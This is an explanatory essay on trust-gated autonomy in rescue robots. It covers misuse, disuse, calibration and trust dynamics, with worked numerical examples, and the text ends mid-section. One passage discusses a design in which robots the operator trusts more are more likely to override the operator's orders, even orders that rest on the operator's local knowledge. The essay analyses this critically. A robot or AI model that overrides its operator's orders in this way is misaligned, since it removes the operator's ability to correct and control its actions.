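# How tying a robot's autonomy to its operator's trust amplifies errors of trust

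## What it means to tie a robot's autonomy to its operator's trust

Under trust-gated autonomy, a robot acts more on its own when its operator trusts it more, and defers more when the operator trusts it less. Engineers who favour this approach want robots to have about as much freedom as the people working with them will accept. Critics reply that operators often trust a robot too much or too little, and that a robot built to follow their trust will act on the mistake and may make it harder for them to notice.

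Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, imagine a human rescuer and several robots searching buildings after an earthquake. Only the robots can sense leaking gas. Suppose the rescuer orders a robot to keep helping an injured victim just as its sensors register a leak that could cause an explosion. The robot can obey, or it can reply that another building has to come first. In Li and Zhang's scheme, the more the rescuer trusts the robot, the more likely it is to override the order. The robot will probably leave to shut off the gas if the rescuer trusts it, and probably stay with the victim while the gas builds up if the rescuer is wary. If the sensor is faulty and there is no leak, the wary rescuer's victim gets help while the trusting rescuer's victim waits for no reason.

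### Autonomy levels and supervisory control

A robot's autonomy is the extent to which it can do its work without outside control. Teleoperation is at the low end, with a person steering the machine throughout. Supervisory control allows more autonomy. A person gives instructions, checks in occasionally and steps in when necessary, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment work. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* uses the example of a delivery robot whose supervisor gives it orders at intervals and can neglect it in between.

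Engineers often rate a robot's autonomy on a scale. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses a ten-point scale adapted from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which provides a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 4 the robot suggests a course of action, and the person can choose another. At level 6 the robot carries out its decision unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone. The scale applies separately to different stages of a task, so a robot can drive down a corridor on its own but leave the choice of corridor to its operator.

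Autonomy is easier to compute with as a single number. Let *a*, between 0 and 1, be the share of tasks or decisions that the robot carries out without the operator. Li and Zhang use a narrower version that counts only disagreements. If α is the probability that the robot follows an order that conflicts with its own reasoning, its autonomy level is 1 − α, so a robot at 0.9 overrides nine in ten such orders.

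### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Researchers have variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk and a kind of behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, sorts these definitions using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance, which means letting the automation do the task, as behaviour.

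Trust influences how much an operator relies on a robot, but does not determine it. An operator may trust a robot and still steer it by hand because handing over would take too long, or may doubt it and let it carry on because three other robots need attention. Operators who are confident in their own skill also tend to prefer manual control. Lee and See warn that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour risks confusing its effects with those of workload and self-confidence. A robot that infers trust from what the operator does could therefore mistake a busy operator for a trusting one. Researchers often confuse trust with reliance too. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in much the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a system's predictions.

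The standard terms for reliance that goes wrong come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, such as failing to monitor the machine. Disuse is neglect or under-use, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with it. For example, an operator who lets a robot choose its route from an outdated map is misusing it, and steering the robot by hand through corridors that it navigates safely alone is disuse.

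People can rely on a machine too much (misuse) or too little (disuse) in nearly the same task. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A contrast-detecting program also classified each picture. In one experiment, the students saw the program's verdict before answering. They erred with probability 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In other experiments, the students answered before seeing the verdict, then chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or the program's. Among students who had learned that the program performed far better than they did, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

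Mistaken trust is only one cause of such choices. In one of the experiments, 23 per cent of the students said they chose as they did because they trusted the program less than themselves, but most had other reasons. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three causes: operators may fail to notice that they have a choice, may misjudge how well each option would perform, or may knowingly pick the worse one. Mistaken trust fits most naturally under misjudgement.

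### Four ways in which trust can fail to match capability

*T* is the operator's trust and *c* is the robot's capability, meaning how likely the robot is to succeed at a given function in a given situation. Both range from 0 to 1. Lee and See give four terms for how well trust matches capability.

Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. A robot that identifies gas leaks correctly six times in ten has capability *c* = 0.6. An operator who trusts it at 0.9 over-trusts it, and one who trusts it at 0.3 distrusts it. Lee and See link over-trust to misuse and distrust to disuse, and later work has mostly kept these pairings. Researchers have tried to improve calibration in many ways, such as telling people how reliable a system is. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications reporting such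 attempts and found laboratory and online studies but no field studies.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a robot finds 95 per cent of victims in clear air and 45 per cent in heavy smoke, while its operator's trust only falls from 0.72 to 0.68. If half the searches take place in smoke, trust and capability both average 0.70, so trust looks perfectly calibrated. But the operator trusts the robot far too little in clear air and far too much in smoke.

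An operator whose trust has high functional specificity has a separate opinion of each function or mode of the robot, while one whose trust has low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole machine. For example, a robot may cross rubble expertly but be poor at telling which victims are injured. An operator who accepts its medical judgements after watching it climb for an hour has extended confidence in one function to another. People can avoid this. Lee and See cite experiments with a simulated process plant in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in other, independent controllers. A robot controller that stores a single trust figure for each robot would discard the distinction between functions even when the operator makes it.

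Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. Suppose dust clogs the robot's gas sensor at noon, lowering the robot's capability from 0.9 to 0.3. At half past twelve the operator's trust is still 0.85, and it doesn't come down until two o'clock. A colleague then cleans the sensor, which restores the robot's capability at once, but the operator keeps doubting the robot for the rest of the afternoon. The slow adjustment causes first over-trust and then distrust, although the operator's trust moves in the right direction each time.

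### The simplest gating rule

In Li and Zhang's basic rule, the robot's autonomy level *a* is proportional to the operator's estimated trust *T*. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest version is *a* = *T*. If the controller estimates trust at 0.8, the robot overrides four in five conflicting orders, and at 0.2 it overrides one in five.

The controller estimates the operator's trust from a probability distribution over possible trust levels, which it updates as it observes the commands and replies that pass between operator and robots. It normally uses the average of that distribution. For dangerous work, Li and Zhang suggest a more risk-averse estimate. This guards against misreading how much the operator trusts the robot, but not against the trust itself being mistaken, because the rule does not include the robot's capability.

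Li and Zhang justify the rule on the grounds that people tend to accept more autonomy from robots they trust more, and that a robot with more autonomy than its operator trusts it with will surprise the operator. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a statistical model to people's choices in a delivery task and likewise found that participants were more likely to deploy the robot autonomously when their trust was high. This finding supports the rule as a description of what people choose, but leaves open whether they chose well.

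Li and Zhang point out that tying autonomy to trust alone can lead to disuse or micromanagement when trust is low, with worse results and more work for the team. Their own system therefore sets autonomy by trust while the relationship is stable, and adds explanations and other attempts to repair trust when the team is new or the operator has lost confidence in the robot.

### Who sets the level, and from what

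Three different arrangements go by similar names, and objections to one do not automatically carry over to the others.

In hand-set autonomy, the operator chooses the level, and trust influences that choice along with workload, self-confidence and other factors. In mixed-initiative systems, the robot can also change the level. A literature search reported in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) found two studies of trust in systems resembling the operator-controlled kind and none in systems resembling mixed initiative. The argument against tying autonomy to trust applies partly to hand-set autonomy. An operator who distrusts a capable robot will tend to hold it back, but is free to try it on a safe task to see what it does. Lee and See note that people sometimes accept worse performance to learn how a system behaves.

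In trust-gated autonomy proper, a controller estimates the operator's subjective trust and sets the level of autonomy from that estimate. It may use questionnaires, bodily signals such as skin conductance and eye movements, observed behaviour or, as in Li and Zhang's system, the record of commands. These readings are hard to interpret. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Much Trust is Enough?* that most trust measures depend on context, so scores are hard to compare between settings. The argument that tying autonomy to trust amplifies errors of trust applies in full here, because operators who set the level by hand can act against their own trust, and this rule removes that option.

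In performance-gated autonomy, the controller computes a score, called "trust", from the robot's results. If a robot has found 18 of the last 20 test leaks, its score is 0.9 and its autonomy rises. The score is an estimate of *c* and does not depend on anyone's attitude. Lee and See describe a related arrangement, adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine according to what each can do in the situation. The argument applies much less to performance-gated autonomy, because an operator's over-trust cannot raise the robot's level. The controller can still set the wrong level if its tests are too few or too easy, and a robot held at low autonomy may produce little new evidence of what it can do.

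Some designs fall between the last two. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a study of 51 participants to model how a supervisor's trust responds to a system's performance. The plan is to build an estimator into the system, which would then adjust its own behaviour to guide the supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. The estimator's input is performance, as in a performance gate, but it tracks a human attitude. The system could treat two supervisors who had watched the same run differently, because some participants' trust reacted unevenly to good and bad results and others' did not. Whether the objection applies to such a system depends on whether the controller uses the estimate to correct the supervisor's trust or simply to follow it.

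### The argument against following trust

The case against trust-gated autonomy has five steps.

1. Trust is often wrong. Operators trust some robots more than their capability warrants and others less. Calibration can also look good on average while trust is badly off for a particular function, situation or moment.

2. The gate makes autonomy follow trust. This is simply what the rule does. Under *a* = *T*, over-trust gives the robot more freedom than its capability supports, and distrust withholds freedom that it could use well. Beltrão and colleagues treat the questionnaire answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust. A proportional gate would respond to the same answer by granting the most autonomy.

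3. Trust lags behind failures. Lee and See report that a fault lowers trust over a period of time, and that trust also recovers gradually once the fault is gone. While it is catching up, the gate holds the robot at a level that suited its earlier condition.

4. Autonomy changes what the operator sees. People may check on highly trusted automation less often, so some of its faults escape them. Automation that carries out actions, such as a controller running a pump, is also hard to judge unless someone is relying on it, so an operator who keeps a robot on manual control gets few chances to watch it succeed. Lee and See describe the resulting loop, in which trust affects use and use affects trust, for automation in general. With a gate in place the controller closes part of that loop by itself.

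5. So errors of trust grow or persist. They grow if the gate makes a given error more costly than it would otherwise have been, which is amplification. They persist if the behaviour that the error produces hides the evidence that would correct it, which is lock-in. Both claims are comparisons, and they depend on the alternative: the same operator, with the same mistaken trust, working with a robot whose autonomy someone has fixed in advance, set by hand or tied to measured performance.

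## How a trust gate turns errors of trust into misuse and disuse

When an operator's trust is mistaken, the harm a trust gate does depends on what the robot and the operator can each do, and on how the operator would have used the robot without the gate. In practice trust changes with experience, but holding it fixed at first lets us separate these influences with simple arithmetic and see what the gate does at a single moment.

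### An example with easy and hard tasks

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. An operator and a robot are searching damaged buildings. Half the tasks are easy, such as checking a room in clear air, and half are hard, such as checking a room full of smoke. The operator succeeds at 90 per cent of both the easy and the hard tasks. The robot succeeds at 98 per cent of the easy tasks and 60 per cent of the hard ones. Together they do best when the robot takes all the easy tasks and the operator takes all the hard ones.

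The robot's autonomy level *a* equals the operator's trust *T*. If the operator fails at a task with probability *h* and the robot with probability *r*, the expected number of failures per task is (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *r*.

Suppose the operator trusts the robot at 0.9 whatever the task. On a hard task, the robot acts nine times in ten, and the expected failure rate is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.37. The operator working alone would fail only 0.10 of the time. This is misuse, and it causes an excess loss of 0.27, which is the increase in the failure rate compared with always giving the task to whoever is better at it. Now suppose the operator trusts the robot at only 0.2. On an easy task, the expected failure rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084, compared with 0.02 if the robot did all the easy tasks. This is disuse, and the excess loss is 0.064.

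The larger error of trust does less damage here. Trust of 0.2 on an easy task is 0.78 below the robot's capability, while trust of 0.9 on a hard task is 0.30 above it, yet the over-trust raises the failure rate about four times as much. Each unit of misplaced autonomy raises the failure rate by the difference between the robot's failure rate and the operator's, which is 0.30 on hard tasks and 0.08 on easy ones. A trust questionnaire cannot measure that difference, so it cannot show how much a given error of trust will matter.

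The example assumes that nobody catches the robot's mistakes. An operator who checked the robot's work and corrected its mistakes would avoid some of the loss. On hard tasks, handing the work over would be harmless only if the operator caught at least three in four of the robot's failures. An operator who trusts the robot too much is unlikely to check that carefully. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, makes the same prediction about drivers who trust the automation.

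### How each kind of error reaches the robot

When the operator's trust is poorly calibrated, the gate sets the robot's autonomy too high or too low. With one easy and one hard task, trust of 0.9 on both gives a total excess loss of 0.278, nearly all of it on the hard task. Trust of 0.2 on both gives 0.124, split almost evenly between the tasks. Doing both by hand would give only 0.08, so in either case the team would do better without the robot.

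Uniform trust also produces misuse and disuse at the same time. At a trust level of 0.2, the gate withholds four in five of the easy tasks that the robot does well and still gives it one in five of the hard tasks that it does badly. Raising the level reduces disuse but increases misuse, so no single level removes both.

Poor resolution increases loss even when trust is right on average. The robot in the example succeeds at 79 per cent of tasks overall. An operator who trusts it at 0.79 in every situation is perfectly calibrated on average, but the gate still gives the robot 79 per cent of the hard tasks. The excess loss is 0.254, only slightly less than for the operator who trusted it at 0.9.

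Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure these two problems separately. They study people who receive a recommendation from an AI system and can accept it or keep their own answer. They define reliance as the probability that a person accepts the recommendation when it differs from the person's own, which resembles Li and Zhang's measure of autonomy in counting only disagreements. They then compare three decision-makers:

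- an ideal one, who uses all the available information and always picks the recommendation more likely to be right;
- an equally well-informed one who has to accept the AI's recommendations exactly as often as the real participants did;
- the real participants.

Reliance loss is the gap between the ideal decision-maker and the constrained one, and it comes from accepting too many or too few recommendations. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained decision-maker and the real participants, and it comes from accepting recommendations in the wrong cases. Reliance loss corresponds roughly to poor calibration, and discrimination loss to poor resolution.

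In the search example, an operator with uniform trust of 0.5 has no reliance loss, because the robot does half the work, as it should. But it does half of each kind of task when it should do all of one kind and none of the other. The resulting excess loss of 0.19 is all discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from earlier experiments. In one, online participants answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants accepted its advice too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Telling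 them the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the review, but a smaller discrimination loss.

These experiments measured how people followed advice on a screen, so they do not show how large either loss would be with a robot. Still, a trust gate that applies one trust figure to every task can only change how much the robot does, so at best it could remove the reliance loss. If operators mostly go wrong by relying on the robot in the wrong situations, a better estimate of their overall trust will not help.

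Low functional specificity has the same effect when the easy and hard tasks are different functions, such as crossing rubble and judging injuries. A controller that stores one trust figure per robot can cause the same loss even if the operator trusts the robot differently for each function. If the operator trusts the robot at 0.95 to cross rubble and at 0.2 to judge injuries, but the controller stores only the average, 0.575, the excess loss is 0.207, compared with 0.064 if the controller stored both figures.

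This design is realistic. In Li and Zhang's model, the trust term depends on the person, the robot and the time, but not on the kind of message or task. Participants in their user study rated their trust in each robot once, on a ten-point scale, before the main trials.

### Passing an error on and making it worse

The figure of 0.37 failures on a hard task comes from comparing the gate with the operator doing every hard task. Even without a gate, an operator who trusts the robot at 0.9 might hand over most hard tasks.

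"Amplifies" can therefore mean two things. In a loose sense, a gate amplifies an error of trust by turning it into failed tasks. In a strict sense, it amplifies the error only if the same operator, with the same mistaken trust, would have lost less without the gate. Only strict amplification is a reason to object to gating in particular, because any arrangement in which operators act on their trust will turn some of their mistakes into failures.

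The comparison depends on what else influences reliance. In Lee and See's model, trust combines with several other things to form an operator's intention to rely on automation:

- workload;
- the effort of switching the automation on;
- perceived risk;
- self-confidence;
- exploratory behaviour, such as trying the automation out to learn about it.

Lack of time or a mistake in setting up the automation can then stop the operator from acting on the intention. Lee and See also expect trust to guide reliance mostly where procedures cannot, and they recommend giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. A rescue service might also require a person to make every medical judgement, however much its staff trust the robot.

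Suppose that without a gate, an operator's reliance on the robot is a weighted average of trust, with weight *w*, and all other influences, or cues, with weight 1 − *w*. The cues take the value 1 when they favour the robot and 0 when they favour the operator. With a gate, reliance depends only on trust.

Suppose trust has half the weight in an operator's decision, and the cues, which have the other half, are correct. On a hard task, an operator with trust of 0.9 sees thick smoke, recognises the risk and feels able to do the job. The robot's share of such tasks is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, and the excess loss is 0.135. The gate doubles this loss to 0.27. It also doubles the loss from distrust. On an easy task, an operator with trust of 0.2 and correct cues would hand over 0.6 of the work and lose 0.032, compared with 0.064 with the gate.

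When the cues are right, the gate multiplies the loss by 1/*w*. If trust has a quarter of the weight (*w* = 1/4), the loss is four times as large. If trust already decides everything, *w* is 1 and the gate leaves the loss unchanged.

The strict claim therefore depends on *w*, which researchers have rarely tried to measure. There is evidence that *w* lies between the extremes. The delivery experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* indicates that trust matters without a gate, even when people have a second task to attend to. Yet the survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) mentions a study in which feedback on performance raised people's reported trust, but their behaviour towards the system did not match it. A gate that used those reports would have raised the robot's autonomy further than the users' behaviour justified.

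*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an experiment in which participants sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot called Otto, which can handle 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time. Participants can change Otto's share of the work whenever they like, and they report how much they trust it every 20 pieces. The researchers plan to examine separately how trust relates to capability, how reliance relates to capability, and how trust relates to reliance. A proportional gate fixes the last relationship in advance by making the robot's share equal to the operator's trust. Measuring how far people depart from that equality when they are free to choose the share would give some idea of how much influence a gate takes away from them.

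The cues must also be accurate enough to be worth keeping, but when trust is badly mistaken, almost any independent source of information improves on it. On a hard task with trust of 0.9, trust is 90 per cent wrong, so the ungated operator does better on average if the cues point the right way more than one time in ten. On an easy task with trust of 0.2, the cues must point the right way more than one time in five.

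Poor cues can do damage even when trust is sound. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who see that a task is difficult may depend on automation more, even accepting its answer when they could judge better themselves. They may also depend on it less if its mistakes become more obvious. Self-confidence can mislead as well. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose performance was based on their own behaviour and so exactly matched theirs.

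Suppose an operator trusts the robot at 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones, but is so busy that every other influence favours handing tasks over. If trust has half the weight, the robot's share of hard tasks rises to 0.6 and the total excess loss is 0.182. A gate that ignored the operator's workload would keep the loss to 0.064. Here the gate helps the team by removing a bad influence on reliance, whereas in the earlier cases it does harm by removing good ones.

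### When following trust helps

The example of the busy operator gives the best argument for gating. A gate can do better even than an operator who always works by hand, if the operator's trust distinguishes well enough between easy and hard tasks. The table gives the excess loss across one easy task and one hard task under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Robot's share, easy | Robot's share, hard | Excess loss, easy | Excess loss, hard | Total |
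|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 0 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Robot does everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Gate, trust of 0.9 on both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.270 | 0.278 |
| Gate, trust of 0.2 on both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.124 |
| Gate, trust of 0.79 on both | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.017 | 0.237 | 0.254 |
| Gate, trust equal to capability | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
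| Gate, trust of 0.95 on easy and 0.2 on hard | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.064 |

With trust of 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones, the gate's excess loss is 0.064, compared with 0.08 for manual work and 0.278 for uniform trust of 0.9. For this robot and this mix of tasks, the gate beats manual work only if the operator's trust is more than 3.75 times as high on easy tasks as on hard ones, because 3.75 is the ratio of the two gaps in failure rate (0.30 to 0.08). If trust on hard tasks rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the excess loss would be 0.094 and the operator would do better alone.

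The general condition is that trust must be higher where the robot is better than the operator and lower where it is worse, by enough to make up for the robot's weakness elsewhere. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove a version of this for teams that combine a person's judgement with an algorithm's. They divide the work into types of case, give the person and the algorithm an average error for each type, and assume that the team's error is a weighted average of the two. They ask when the team does better overall than either the person or the algorithm alone, which is called complementarity.

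They show that a team using the same weight in every case can never achieve complementarity. A team in which one member is at least as good as the other at everything can't either, because it would do best to leave all the work to that member. Otherwise, a team achieves complementarity exactly when the covariance between the weight and its members' relative strength is high enough. Covariance is high when two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together.

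In the search example, let *d* be the operator's failure rate minus the robot's, so that *d* is 0.08 on easy tasks and −0.30 on hard ones. Its average is −0.11, because the robot is worse overall. The gate beats manual work, and therefore also beats giving the robot everything, if the covariance of *T* and *d* is greater than 0.11 times average trust. With trust of 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones, the covariance is 0.071 and the threshold is 0.063, so the gate beats manual work. With uniform trust, the covariance is zero, so the gate never does.

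Donahue and colleagues show that a team's accuracy depends on when each member's opinion counts for more. In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctor's answers are off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm's by 0.5. In two scenarios, the doctor and the algorithm have equal influence overall, and each one's errors on each type of patient are the same in both. If the doctor's opinion counts for more on the patients where the doctor is worse, the team's average error is 0.79, worse than either alone. If it counts for more on the patients where the doctor is better, the error falls to 0.53. To get the error below 0.5, the researchers also had to make the doctor's and the algorithm's strengths differ more, which brought it to 0.45 in a third scenario.

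A trust gate could produce the worst of these patterns if people trusted a machine more as a task became harder. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* refers to evidence that they sometimes do. If the operator in the search example had a trust of 0.2 in the robot on easy tasks and 0.95 on hard ones, the excess loss would be 0.349, higher than if the robot did everything.

As the table shows, even an operator whose trust exactly matches the robot's capability on each kind of task, 0.98 and 0.60, loses 0.182 under a proportional gate. This is because the right allocation depends on how the robot compares with the operator. A robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is worth using if the operator would succeed half the time, but not if the operator would succeed nine times in ten. Under the rule *a* = *T*, the robot gets 60 per cent of the work in both cases.

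A different gate could compare trust with self-confidence, giving the robot a task only when the operator trusts it more than they trust themselves. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports a traditional view that people tend to rely on automation in roughly this way, though newer studies have questioned it. If both trust and self-confidence were accurate, this gate would divide the example's tasks perfectly. But it would be brittle, because an operator whose uniform trust fell from 0.91 to 0.89 would go from giving the robot every task to giving it none.

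The mix of work also matters. If there were nine easy tasks to every hard one, the robot would be better on average, so a gate with uniform trust would beat manual work but do worse than full autonomy. A gate with trust of 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones would do better than both, with an excess loss over ten tasks of 0.096, against 0.30 for full autonomy and 0.72 for manual work. The case for following trust is therefore strongest when the robot is usually the better choice and operators can recognise the exceptions.

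Even then, the benefit is uneven. Donahue and colleagues prove that a team cannot achieve complementarity and also improve on the unaided person in every type of case. In the search example, the successful gate raises failures on hard tasks from 0.10 to 0.16 but makes up for it on easy ones. Manual work would again be better if a failure in a smoke-filled room were more than about 1.3 times as harmful as one in a clear room, which is probably true in a rescue.

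Studies differ on whether operators' trust distinguishes well enough between situations. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust did not follow changes in the automation's reliability. But Lee and See cite work in which training air traffic controllers about where a decision aid was reliable made their trust in it more appropriate. A trust gate relies on the resolution and specificity of trust, which Lee and See consider especially important when automation's performance depends heavily on its surroundings.

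### What the operator knows and the robot cannot sense

One defence of trust gating is that operators often know things that are not in the robot's data. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge how a boiler was running from its sound, the colour of the fire and the smell, and who felt uncomfortable when computers took him away from these cues. Donahue and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who may learn things from talking with a patient that an algorithm reading the medical record will miss. If an operator's trust reflects such knowledge, ignoring that trust discards information.

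The objection is correct that trust can contain information that measured performance lacks, and the search example can show this. Suppose two corridors look identical to the robot's sensors, but a firefighter has told the operator that the floor of one has been burning from below. The robot will succeed 98 per cent of the time on the sound floor and 60 per cent on the weak one. A performance gate, which sets autonomy from the robot's record, cannot distinguish the corridors. If it compares the robot's average success rate of 79 per cent in such corridors with the operator's 90 per cent, it leaves both to the operator, with an excess loss of 0.08. An operator who knows about the floor might trust the robot at 0.95 in the sound corridor and 0.2 in the weak one, and the excess loss under a trust gate would then be only 0.064.

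To use this information, a gate has to measure the operator's trust in the robot for this task at this moment. A rating given before the shift, or an average over the last hour, will not reflect the news about the floor. Trust is also an imprecise way to communicate that news. If the operator could tell the controller to keep the robot out of the second corridor, the excess loss would be zero.

In Li and Zhang's rescue simulation, the human can ask a robot what it is doing or tell it to go to a building, but cannot explain why. If the operator orders a robot away from a building because of something the robot cannot sense, the robot will register only a conflict with its own plan. High trust makes the robot more likely to override orders, so it is more likely to ignore good local knowledge from an operator who trusts it. Two of the study's 16 participants suggested that people would still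 need a way to override the robots or stop using them.

The robots in the simulation have a better way to share information. A robot that detects the gas leak can reply to an order by describing what it found and asking the operator to decide again. This doesn't require first settling which partner has more authority. Operators could have a similar channel, such as a button that marks a room as dangerous.

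Using such a channel takes time, though, and someone directing six robots may not be able to give a reason for every order. Operators also cannot always put what they have noticed into words, as the boiler operator's account suggests. In those cases, a trust estimate that changes from room to room might be the only information the controller receives about what the operator knows.

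## Models of when feedback corrects trust errors and when it locks them in

The examples so far hold the operator's trust fixed. In practice, operators learn from what a robot does, so mistaken trust may correct itself within a few tasks or may last indefinitely. An error that adds 0.27 failures per task adds about three over ten tasks and 270 over a thousand, so the harm done by a trust gate depends heavily on how long errors last.

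### The loop between trust and evidence

Lee and See describe a closed loop in which trust affects how much operators use automation, and use determines how much of its behavior they see. Operators therefore get little evidence about a system they don't use, and Lee and See conclude that, in most cases, people have to rely on automation before their trust in it can grow. This applies less to automation that only provides information. For example, if a program highlights possible targets, an operator can check whether the highlights are right without relying on them.

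People check automation less when they trust it, and the failures they miss don't affect their trust, so it may keep growing even when the automation occasionally fails. Checking less is not always a mistake, since checking a reliable machine takes time the operator could spend on something else, and Lee and See mention an argument that this can be the best policy.

When trust changes slowly, it adds a time delay to the feedback loop. Lee and See expect this delay to make reliance unstable, because the operator is reacting to how the machine performed some time ago.

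The loop may also magnify small differences between people. An operator who is slightly more willing to try a new machine switches it on and comes to trust it by watching it work, while a less willing one stays with manual control and trusts the machine less over time. Lee and See cite a study in which people trusted and used automation less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improved, and they suggest that distrust and disuse may have been reinforcing each other.

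### A simple equation for changing trust

Lee and See report that, after a fault, trust changes most at first and then by smaller and smaller amounts, along an exponential curve. They base this on Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which a time-series equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives an equation of this kind, in which current trust depends on previous trust and on the system's present and previous performance. A simpler version uses only the previous trust and the latest result:

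new trust = old trust + *k* × (result − old trust)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *k* is the fraction of the gap between trust and the result that closes each time. If *k* is 0.1, trust of 0.8 rises to 0.82 after a success and falls to 0.72 after a failure.

Suppose the operator sees every result and the robot's capability is *c*. Starting from trust *T*₀, average trust after *n* tasks is *c* + (*T*₀ − *c*) × (1 − *k*)ⁿ, where *k* is the fraction by which the average gap between trust and capability shrinks with each task. Average trust therefore approaches capability wherever it started. For an error to lock in, the model needs a further assumption about what the operator sees.

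The equation is simplified. For example, it uses the same *k* for successes and failures, although Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that failures changed people's trust more than successes did.

### What a lag costs

The numbers in the following examples are made up. Suppose an all-or-nothing gate lets a robot act alone while its operator's trust is at least 0.6. Below that, the operator does the task and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The robot has been succeeding 95 per cent of the time, and the operator's trust is 0.95. Then dust clogs the robot's sensor and its success rate drops to 50 per cent.

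With *k* at 0.1, average trust is 0.603 after 14 tasks and 0.593 after 15. The robot therefore acts alone for 15 tasks and fails at 7.5 of them on average, while the operator would have failed at 1.5. The lag varies with luck. If the robot failed its first five tasks, a one in 32 chance, trust would already be below 0.6.

An operator who learned faster would shorten the lag. With *k* at 0.3, the robot would act alone for five tasks and fail at 2.5 of them on average. But bad luck would also mislead the operator more easily. Two failures in a row would lower trust from 0.95 to 0.47 and stop a robot that was working well from acting alone. With *k* at 0.1, it would take five failures in a row to stop it.

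Measured performance can lag too. A performance gate whose score moved a tenth of the way towards each result would allow the same 15 mistakes, and a robot with its autonomy fixed at the highest level would go on failing until someone stepped in. The lag is a disadvantage of a trust gate only if the alternative would react sooner. An operator who set the level by hand might see the dust and take over immediately, while still trusting the robot in general.

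Lags do more harm when capability keeps changing. Suppose a robot checks five clear rooms, then five smoky ones, then five clear ones, and so on. Its capability is 0.95 in clear rooms and 0.5 in smoky ones. It announces a verdict on every room, so the operator can always see whether it was right, but the gate lets it act alone only while trust is at least 0.75. Once trust settles into a regular cycle, with *k* at 0.1, its average value before each room is:

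| | 1st room | 2nd room | 3rd room | 4th room | 5th room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Smoky | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The robot acts alone in one clear room out of five and in two smoky rooms out of five. The gate therefore makes the wrong choice in six rooms out of ten, which is worse than tossing a coin. Its choices cause one extra failure per ten rooms, compared with 0.25 if the operator checked every room by hand. The evidence is never hidden in this example, and the operator's trust always moves in the right direction, but it changes too late. Without the gate, the operator could see the smoke and decide whether the robot should act alone.

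### How distrust can hide the evidence against it

In the example of the clogged sensor, trust is 0.593 when the robot stops acting alone. If a colleague then cleans the sensor, the robot's capability goes back to 0.95. But the operator never finds out, because the robot no longer does any tasks, so trust stays at 0.593 and the robot stays idle.

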